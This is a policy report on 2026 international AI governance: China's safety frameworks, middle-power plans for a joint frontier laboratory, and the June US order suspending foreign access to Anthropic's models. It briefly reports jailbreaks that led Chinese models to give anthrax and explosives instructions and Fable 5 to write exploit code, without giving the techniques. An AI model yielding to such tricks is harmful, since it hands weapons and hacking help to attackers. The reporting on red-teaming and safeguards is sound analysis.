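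Tests of the models themselves are more direct evidence. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, Concordia's monitoring project reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August the project's risk indices had risen severalfold. An earlier test by the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found weak safeguards even against misuse. Its *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reported that a simple, years-old trick made models from DeepSeek and Alibaba give instructions for making anthrax and explosives. The piece was a response to a *Nature* article that had urged governments to join WAICO on the grounds that China led the world in AI governance.

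### The fear of containment

Chinese officials fear that AI safety will become another reason to hold their country back. When the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called Anthropic's position a "Cold War playbook". A social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had already warned that safety talks could be used to contain China's technological rise.

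Amodei's proposal gives them grounds for suspicion. He wants a slower pace, but he also wants to preserve the American lead by blocking chip sales to China, restricting unauthorised distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) and preventing the theft of model weights. The dangers may still be real. Framework 3.0 lists many of them, and China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that month that advanced American models could threaten his country's critical infrastructure.

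Some Americans suspect China of using safety talks to slow the United States. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, thinks long-term cooperation is necessary but sees little willingness in China to make and keep robust commitments. If he is right, a joint promise to slow down might restrain only the United States. A China specialist told Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used the Biden-era talks mainly to gather information, and that she would judge its seriousness by whether it sent technical experts.

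The evidence that China has a plan to slow its rival is weak. A government with such a plan might have welcomed the American executives' calls for restraint, but Chinese state media attacked them. The doubt about compliance is better founded, because outsiders can see little of what Chinese developers do. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argues that without such visibility, leaders on both sides will assume that the other is sacrificing safety to win. More disclosure would help even if neither government trusted the other's motives.

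### Unofficial talks

Scholars, former officials and scientists can discuss these subjects without committing their governments. The Korea Times reported that Chinese and Western groups have held about a dozen such dialogues since 2023. Brookings and Tsinghua University began an older one in 2019, which focused on military AI. It produced a shared glossary, which was useful because the two sides often meant different things by the same term.

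The best-known series on frontier risks is the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two senior Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first meeting. The participants agreed on increasingly specific proposals:

- **Ditchley Park, England, October 2023:** governments should require registration of the most capable models, and developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
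- **Beijing, March 2024:** no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power improperly, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own or deceive its makers.
- **Venice, September 2024:** states should prepare together for AI emergencies, require developers to show that their models are safe, and fund research on verification.
- **Shanghai, July 2025:** developers should provide evidence of safety before deployment, and states should agree on red lines that others can verify.

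Singapore has hosted a related effort to agree on research priorities. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Bengio, Russell, Yao and Zhang on its steering committee, along with Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. All took part in a personal capacity.

It is hard to show that any of this influenced official policy. China's first safety framework mentioned self-replication and power-seeking six months after participants at the Beijing meeting had warned of both. But those ideas were already common among AI researchers, and ministers in Seoul had discussed similar dangers in May 2024. Framework 3.0 attributes its examples to industry reports, which would have reached Chinese officials without any dialogue.

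The most plausible route is through people who work in both settings. Zhou chairs a new AI safety group at TC260, the committee behind the framework, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its counterpart to the foreign safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment described the launch as a sign of how China's debate on catastrophic risks was changing. These connections let scientists bring ideas from abroad to Chinese officials, though no public record shows that a particular rule began in an unofficial meeting.

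## Early 2026: plans for middle powers to pool resources

While China was promoting WAICO to developing countries, Canada was appealing to richer ones. In January 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that middle powers should rely more on each other and less on any great power.

Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, argued that great powers now use tariffs, financial systems and supply chains to coerce countries that depend on them. The natural response is to seek strategic autonomy, the ability to act without another state's permission or supplies. But if every country pursues it alone, all end up poorer, so Carney proposed sharing the cost. He also warned against bargaining alone with a hegemon, because countries that do so compete to be the most accommodating.

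Carney devoted one sentence to AI and did not mention its dangers. He said that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers". Hyper-scalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. *Carney’s Middle Powers Race to Thwart US-China Dominance of AI* (Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues, 2026) called the line almost a throwaway.

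His argument is harder to apply to AI than to most goods. A country that depends too much on one buyer for its minerals can look for other buyers, but frontier models come almost entirely from two countries. To diversify, middle powers would have to create a new supplier.

### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the fourth global AI summit in February. Its declaration had been endorsed by 88 countries and organisations when it was published on 21 February, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91 three days later. China endorsed it, as did the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris. Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel also endorsed it, which suggests that the declaration requires little of its signatories.

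The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The signatories "take note" of a charter on access to AI, a collection of successful applications and a network of scientific institutions. In a short passage on security, they recognise the importance of voluntary, industry-led measures and welcome a shared library of tools and benchmarks. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control.

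*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models more thoroughly in neglected languages and cultures. Wider language testing could help safety a little, because safeguards that work in English sometimes fail in other languages. Unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise limits what a company may build.

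India mainly wanted access to AI and investment in it. Its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion in investment over two years. The two largest pledges, from the conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance's runs for seven years and Adani's until 2035.

European delegates worried more about dependence, especially after Donald Trump's attempts to acquire Greenland. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said every organisation that relies on AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) lists stronger global governance among the EU's aims.

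*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) credits India with championing middle powers as a third path, yet India joined the American-led Pax Silica the same week. Michael Kratsios, the American science adviser, told delegates that strategic autonomy was achievable and that America wanted to help. He meant that countries should build their own systems on top of American technology, which would leave America able to shut those systems off.

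Critics thought the summits had lost their original purpose. Sinha (2026) wrote in *India’s AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity* that the move away from safety had "reached its logical conclusion". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors more urgently than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome. In *India’s AI summit is trying to do too much*, Transformer expected safety to get more attention than in Paris. The declaration does have a security passage, but it is much weaker than the Bletchley text, which named the dangers.

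Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) saw better prospects in smaller gatherings. Two plans already in circulation fitted that advice.

### The Blueprint and the club

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers build frontier models together. Its 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio and researchers at institutes in Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and South Korea. Shortly before the New Delhi summit, ECFR published its own plan for a club of AI middle powers.

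| | Blueprint, November 2025 | ECFR's club, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | "Bridge powers" with strong AI skills but too little scale; no list of countries | The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea |
| Governance | Governments oversee, appointed managers run the project | The EU leads; no voting rules |
| Cost | Tens of billions of dollars for infrastructure; no total | Members pay towards the EU's €20 billion computing programme; no total |
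| Computing | Pooled public machines, including five European sites with over 100,000 chips each | Members open their machines to each other |
| Safety | A founding goal, without thresholds or outside tests | Possible later cooperation on governance |

The Blueprint starts from the premise that a country that adopts American or Chinese AI exposes itself to data theft, service cuts and bad terms of trade, while a country that avoids foreign AI falls behind economically and militarily. Open-weight models partly solve this problem, but Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to block their release once they become dangerous enough.

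Their case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so ten countries that share one training run can each pay a tenth of what they would have paid alone. The cost of running the model grows with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use.

The Blueprint estimates that cost by starting with $480 million for a leading training run in 2025 and multiplying by 2.4 each year, which gives about $6.6 billion in 2028. It estimates that the computers for such a run cost $3 billion in 2025 and multiplies that by 1.9 each year, which gives $20.6 billion in 2028. These figures cover one run and one cluster. A leading developer may need several of each, along with many smaller experiments, so the full cost of staying at the frontier is much higher.

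Abecassis and colleagues also expect middle powers to attract researchers back home. They found that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either work in or come from countries other than the United States and China. This figure overstates the available talent because it would include, for example, a Canadian who has spent decades in California and doesn't want to leave.

The Blueprint relies mostly on incentives for safety. The project would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, and a reputation for responsible work would attract researchers who distrust the large companies. Shared control would also make it harder for one government to misuse the models. These are reasons to expect more care, but nobody outside the project would check that it was being careful, and the plan gives no one the job of stopping a dangerous training run.

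ECFR's plan is looser. Members would fund joint research into alternatives to today's methods, such as AI for robots, and share the results with poorer countries. Canada, for example, could pay to use European computers and open its own in return. ECFR would postpone regulation because most of the proposed members prefer to promote innovation, and a club that began with rules might never form. The drawback is that members could spend years building more capable systems before they agreed on any limits.

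### Airbus and CERN

Supporters of pooling point to two European successes. The Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* takes the particle physics laboratory near Geneva as its model, while Public AI's *Airbus for AI* uses the aircraft maker instead. The Blueprint cites both.

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954. They shared the cost of its machines roughly in proportion to national income. Its convention requires open publication and excludes military work. The first accelerator started in 1957, but the discovery behind the laboratory's first Nobel Prize came only in 1983.

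Airbus pooled factories, government loans and airline orders. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build its first aircraft, which entered service in 1974. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Five years from agreement to product was fast for an aircraft, but at the growth rate in the Blueprint, a leading training run becomes about 80 times as expensive in that time. An airliner also sells for decades, whereas newer models overtake a frontier model within months.

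The difference in spending is even larger. CERN spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. According to Brookings, five American technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI.

Secrecy is another problem for the comparison with CERN and Airbus. CERN can publish its findings because measurements such as a particle's mass cannot be used to build weapons. A joint AI laboratory that published its best model might give dangerous capabilities to anyone who downloaded it. Airbus kept secrets, but its partners made different parts of the plane, and a thief could not copy those parts like files. A model's trained parameters are files, and each member that holds a copy is another place they could be stolen from.

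Airbus is still a useful lesson in organisation. Brookings contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European project to link cloud services, which spent years on standards and produced no rival to the American companies. Airbus had a single company responsible for delivery, and its customers placed binding orders. Its first aircraft also used American engines, so a project can succeed with a foreign supplier as long as that supplier keeps selling.

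### Money, chips and rivalry

Leicht (2026), a sceptic, makes the best attempt at a full cost estimate in *The Moonshot*. He wrote it in June, after an American order had led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model for all users. He estimates that a serious frontier project would cost about $500 billion over four years. Some $275–300 billion would pay for 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to house them, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts of power. Staff would cost another $65 billion. He sets aside $80 billion for what he calls bribes, such as energy subsidies and payments to regions that host data centres, to keep voters from turning against the project.

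Leicht admits that his numbers could be well off, but he is confident of their order of magnitude. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for seven AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for companies and universities to share. Income Magazine's *Pentru a rămâne în cursa inteligenței artificiale, Uniunea Europeană lansează o licitație* gives minimum sizes that add up to about 600,000 high-performance processors, a fifth of what Leicht wants. The Blueprint had counted on large sites by 2027, but the first gigafactory will probably open in 2028.

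Abecassis and colleagues reply that DeepSeek and Mistral got fairly close to the frontier for less money, and they want the project to bet on new methods instead of matching American spending. Leicht thinks such bets are worth making but unlikely to be enough, because the low costs quoted for Chinese models leave out most of the research behind them. Leicht also expects that if a better method exists, a company with far more computers will probably find it first.

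Brookings proposes a less ambitious goal, in which middle powers concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where customers care who controls the system, and use foreign models where they can do so safely. Even this would take several hundred billion dollars, far more than existing European programmes can supply. It suggests raising part of the money by committing a share of public purchasing in advance, since EU authorities already spend about €2 trillion a year on such purchasing.

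Any of these projects would also need American chips, which Washington could withhold. *The Moonshot* suggests that the coalition threaten to hold back the Dutch lithography machines that Nvidia's suppliers depend on. That would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby for the project. Brookings advises against threats, which could provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The threat is more plausible as a last resort than as a policy, because the same countries need American security guarantees.

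*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) avoids the chip problem by proposing that the United States lead a joint project with its allies. The allies would gain a frontier model but remain dependent on the United States.

Keeping a coalition together might be harder than paying for it. EU governments already compete over who will host the computers and whose national champion will lead. Leicht doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, and expects Washington to tempt members away with data centres or exemptions from export controls. Airbus had a similar problem with membership. Britain helped to plan its first aircraft, withdrew in 1969 and returned only ten years later.

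The United States may try to discourage a middle-power coalition before one forms. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, which Reuters reported in August 2026, telling recipients that they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The wording was apparently aimed at WAICO, but it could also cover a middle-power club. It is unclear whether officials sent the letter.

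Proponents have suggested ways to deal with defection. The Brookings proposal would give members access in return for contributions and decide large allocations by supermajority, so that no single country could block them. Under Leicht's plan, each government would commit most of its contribution at the start and lose it if it left. That would discourage departures, but it would also deter some governments from joining.

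### Would a third project worsen the race?

The 2013 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is a rough guide to the effect of adding a competitor. If a third team joins two teams that know nothing of each other's progress, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds. To bring the risk back down, the teams' enmity would have to fall by a third.

A middle-power project would start far behind, so it would probably add less danger than the model implies. But if it succeeded, the leaders would have another rival close behind them. The Blueprint gives them some cause for alarm, since it lists stronger armed forces among the benefits and urges governments to act quickly while they still have the chance.

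Abecassis and colleagues argue that the project could instead reduce the danger. A responsible laboratory would compete for scarce researchers, which might push companies to become more careful, and members would have more influence in negotiations over global rules. The second effect is more convincing, because a government with its own frontier model would be much harder to leave out of talks, whereas the race has continued even though researchers have had safety-minded employers to choose from for years. That influence helps safety only if members use it to seek limits, and ECFR's proposed members mostly do not want them yet.

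In a LessWrong post, eva b argues instead that middle powers cannot win the race, so they should sign a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence without waiting for the superpowers to join. This would avoid adding a competitor, but the signatories would have to restrain the two countries most able to resist them.

### What governments had funded by December 2026

By early December 2026, no government had publicly committed money to the Blueprint or to ECFR's club. Their supporters could cite some related projects, nearly all European.

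The largest is the gigafactory programme, for which eighteen EU countries and the Commission plan to provide about €10 billion and hope to attract another €20 billion from companies. Income Magazine reports that the Commission has signed supply agreements with the American chipmakers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The programme puts public money into shared computers, as both plans recommend, but it does not create a joint laboratory. The Commission intends the capacity for European users, so the programme lacks the exchange with Canada, Britain and others that ECFR had in mind.

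On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris to create a joint laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that a consortium of states will own the non-profit laboratory, which will choose its own projects and researchers. The French presidency values the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including AMD and the German group Schwarz, account for €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help.

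The seven governments are still considering whether to add 100 million hours of processor time a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, fewer than half the 27,500 that Japan's industrial AI project Noetra plans to use. The European laboratory will study AI that predicts how physical scenes change, new learning methods and tools for science, rather than try to match current frontier models. Its organisers hope to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

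At the same Paris meeting, eight companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, promised to work together on computing and chip design, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen justified the spending by pointing to American and Chinese restrictions on advanced technology. The new laboratory's announced research themes did not include safety, although middle powers had begun seeking common safety rules in separate talks that autumn.

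## April to July 2026: American limits on foreign access to models

A joint middle-power laboratory would need years to produce a competitive model. Until then, governments, banks and hospitals in the middle powers will continue to depend on American companies for the best AI. In June 2026 they lost access to two of the newest models without warning.

### Mythos and its first users

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public because it did not yet have safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. It gave access to eleven partners, all American, including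 Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers got a similar model.

Central bankers and finance officials who met in Washington that month privately raised Mythos as often as slow growth or debt, according to the Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning*. The alarm also helped revive official talks between Washington and Beijing.

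Most foreign institutions had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. On 1 June, nearly eight weeks after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency would be the first EU body to get the model. The next day, Anthropic extended access to 150 more organisations in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, listed France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand among the countries.

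On 9 June, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

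The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders can check its claim about other models.

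In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, gave Congress the government's public explanation for the order. He said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the ...", S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said it had not gone through an interagency review, because letters of this kind do not need one. The State and Defense departments, which would normally weigh the effect on allies, therefore had no formal say.

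Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

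The second power is an odd basis for a rule that covered every foreigner, including Dutch and Japanese users as well as Russian ones. Both powers also depend on whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the department could already control it.

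The government's best reply is that access transfers some of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can use it for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this is enough. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation should not make access an export. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

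That argument matters to allies because, if access counts as an export, Washington can cut off any American model or AI cloud service abroad with a private letter to one company.

### How access came back

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating Mythos 5 access for its international partners on 30 June. On 1 July it announced that access to both models was restored, but did not say whether this covered every foreign partner.

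In return, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, prompt notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official research. It also trained a new filter that stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though harmless requests are also refused more often than before.

OpenAI had meanwhile accepted limits on GPT-5.6. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, says the government had asked the company to start with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The group had about 20 members, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. OpenAI complied but objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It released the model to the public on 9 July, after more government testing.

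Whether this was a restriction is disputed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, and a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was formally right, because Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and only invites developers to share models with the government up to 30 days before release. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow that route. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after Anthropic had to switch off its models, so it had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

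### Who is safer when a model is withheld

A model that finds flaws for defenders will also find them for criminals, and every new user adds a risk of misuse or theft. A government that has just learned what such a model can do may reasonably want a few weeks to repair its own systems before allowing foreign access. However, Leicht points out in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers* that middle powers need access to the best foreign defensive tools to be safe from AI-powered attacks.

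Which concern should take priority depends on timing, because withholding a model helps an ally only if it delays attackers for longer than it delays the ally. In an invented example, attackers will have a comparable model in six months, and a national health service needs four months with today's model to repair its own software. With immediate access, it finishes two months before the attackers are ready. If Washington makes it wait three months, it finishes in month seven and is exposed for a month. But if the restriction also delays the attackers by four months, the health service finishes three months before they are ready.

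If Anthropic's findings are right, the June order did badly on this test, because attackers could already get the capability described in the Amazon report from other models, one of them Chinese. The test is harder to apply to the full abilities of Mythos 5, which no other public model matched. Allies also get some protection without access. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos found, customers in every country get the fix. But these fixes don't give allies a check of software that only they use, such as the control system of a national power grid.

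Nationality was also a poor guide to who was dangerous. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, the order would have cut off a German power company that Anthropic had vetted and left Fable 5 available to an American criminal. Restricting access to vetted partners, as Anthropic had done since April, deals with the danger more directly.

The order also hindered testing because it contained no exception for allied governments. Britain's AI Security Institute would have needed a licence to continue its work on Fable 5. Anthropic names only the American safety institute as having tested the repaired safeguards.

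The loss may have been smaller than it looked. Anthropic said that the order did not affect its other models, which apparently include the Mythos Preview that foreign partners had been using. If so, they lost the newer version but kept one that was only slightly older.

### What the G7 agreed at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was still in force. On the last day they had lunch with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with smaller developers such as Mistral and Canada's Cohere.

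Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He asked Washington to share its most advanced AI and warned that American companies would lose value if they could switch off access like a light. France would spend more on its own industry in case cooperation failed. Ursula von der Leyen made a gentler case at the lunch, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). She said that Europe and America already relied on each other's technology and that their financial systems were connected. A weakly defended European bank could therefore cause problems in America.

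Macron hoped to get round the ban through "trusted partners" and had discussed options with Dario Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences. The G7 leaders discussed the scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, but did not adopt it.

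The G7 leaders adopted only modest measures. In their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to study the risks and opportunities of AI, and a group of cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate". The statement does not mention access to models, and its call for all countries to avoid "arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a passage about energy and supply chains. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports a separate commitment to share data and work towards impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models. Macron also said that several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards, according to DPA's *Macron calls for global AI rules, warns of risks to democracies* (2026).

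Stargardter (2026), in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, reported that Macron predicted progress on access within weeks, and the controls were gone in 13 days. Allied pressure, including Macron's, may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did. The first exemptions went to American organisations, and Anthropic's account of the settlement is about new safeguards and promises to Washington.

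In France, the order strengthened the argument for strategic autonomy. A deputy in the Assemblée nationale asked the economy minister which sovereign alternatives the country could count on the next time a foreign power cut off its access to AI.

### Carnegie's four scenarios

The most systematic answer came on 28 October from the Carnegie Endowment. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two colleagues, 2026) argues that the right strategy depends on two things that no middle power controls: how fast frontier AI improves, and the "frontier premium", which is the gap in ability between the leading models and cheap ones, including open-source models.

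The paper calls the scenario with fast progress and a large gap Chokepoint World. A few companies pull ahead because they have the most computing power, prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States keeps its lead in chips and can restrict the best models, which by then have serious military uses. Middle powers need something that Washington would be reluctant to lose, such as a position in the AI supply chain.

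The paper calls the other scenarios Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The table's conditions and strategies for these three are inferred from their names and the two variables, and its last two columns apply all four scenarios to particular countries. New Zealand was on the list of partner countries in June but makes nothing that the AI supply chain depends on.

| Scenario | Conditions | Strategy | The Netherlands | New Zealand |
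|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast progress, large gap | Hold something the United States needs | Use its chip-making machines as a reason for continued access | Seek access for government cyber defenders, through closer ties to Washington |
| Tiered Access | Slow progress, large gap | Qualify as a trusted customer and get the terms in writing | Offer secure facilities and cooperation on export controls | Meet the same security standards and negotiate with other small states |
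| Transform or Die | Fast progress, small gap | Change institutions and defences quickly | Retrain workers and repair public systems | The same, with little disadvantage |
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow progress, small gap | Use AI better than competitors do | Apply it in engineering and logistics | Apply it in farming and public services |

The difference between the two countries is largest in the first row and almost disappears in the last two, where anyone can run a good model without American permission. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) had already argued that in those scenarios middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

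New Zealand's options are weakest when it most needs access to American models. The Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that countries pool their resources and threaten to switch to open-weight models if Washington restricts access. This threat is credible when open-weight models are nearly as good as the best American ones, but access to the best models then matters less. If the gap is large, American officials know that switching would mean accepting a much worse model. Chatham House discusses alignment with a superpower as the remaining choice for states with little capacity of their own, though alignment deepens the dependence that the June order exposed.

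The evidence from 2026 does not show which scenario is coming. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of finding and exploiting flaws, 80 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and that it needed about a third as much output. That is fast progress and a small gap between companies. But both companies are American and subject to the same export controls, so the relevant gap for a foreign government is between their models and the best model Washington cannot withhold.

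Given this uncertainty, Carnegie advises favoring strategies that work in several scenarios. It considers supply-chain leverage valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable in the most dangerous ones.

### Can the Netherlands use its leverage safely?

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. No middle power has a stronger position in the supply chain, yet the Netherlands lost access in June along with everyone else. This is weak evidence that leverage doesn't deter, because officials wrote the order without an interagency review and may never have considered the Dutch reaction. It does show that leverage cannot deter officials who aren't thinking about it.

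An open threat would have other problems. Anthropic disabled its models within a day of receiving the order, whereas stopping deliveries of new ASML machines would take months or years to reduce the supply of AI chips, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they already own. Refusing to service those machines would work sooner, but it would first hurt manufacturers in Taiwan and South Korea, which had no part in the order.

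Washington could also respond in kind. As Brookings notes, American export rules cover some chip-making equipment made abroad, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources developed and built in California. Trump could add tariffs, which would fall on the whole EU because its members share a trade policy. The Dutch government, which issues the export licences, would therefore be putting 26 other EU countries at risk as well as its own.

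Recent cases suggest that retaliation comes quickly. In October 2025, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need, and Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the next day. Three weeks later, both sides suspended their measures for a year. China's leverage worked, but China could withstand a trade war far better than the Netherlands. That autumn, the Dutch took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen, and within days Beijing blocked exports from the company's Chinese factories. Carmakers began to run short of parts, and in November the Dutch suspended their order.

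A quieter approach seems less likely to provoke Washington. Forethought, a research group, argues that middle powers' leverage rests on America's need for their help against China. Washington has repeatedly asked the Netherlands to limit ASML's sales to Chinese customers. The next time it asks, the Dutch could request written guarantees of model access for their cyber defenders in return. American officials would have less reason to punish an ordinary trade between allies than a threat to stop deliveries. But Beijing might retaliate instead, as it did over Nexperia, and a written guarantee would depend on an American administration willing to keep it.

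## May to December 2026: the US-China dialogue and the incident channel

The Trump administration agreed to discuss AI risks with China a month before it cut its allies off from Fable 5. The two governments had held no official talks on the subject since the Geneva meeting of May 2024. By the end of September 2026, they had completed a first round and promised a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents. In their documents, Beijing calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue and Washington calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue.

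### Why Washington changed its mind

Anthropic announced Mythos five weeks before Donald Trump flew to Beijing. According to the Americans, the Chinese delegation in Geneva had seen runaway AI as a remote danger, but both governments already understood the danger of a model that could help break into a bank. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Cooperation against criminals is also easier to agree on than limits on development, because neither government has to risk falling behind in AI.

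Trump's confidence in the American lead in AI may also have made him more willing to talk. Kyle Chan of Brookings said it gave him more leeway, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In September, Trump put the lead at a year or more, but by one measure it was shrinking. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence found leading Chinese models about 3% behind on benchmark scores in October, compared with 15% earlier in the year. Both estimates could be right, because a small gap in scores can still take months to close. If Trump was willing to talk because he felt safely ahead, though, losing that lead could reduce his interest.

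Relations were improving more generally. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that Washington had eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, and that Beijing had suspended its rare earth controls until November.

Chinese commentators summarised by Asia Times (2026) said Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in Shanghai. But China formed those partnerships in July, two months after Trump agreed to the dialogue.

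### From Beijing to New York

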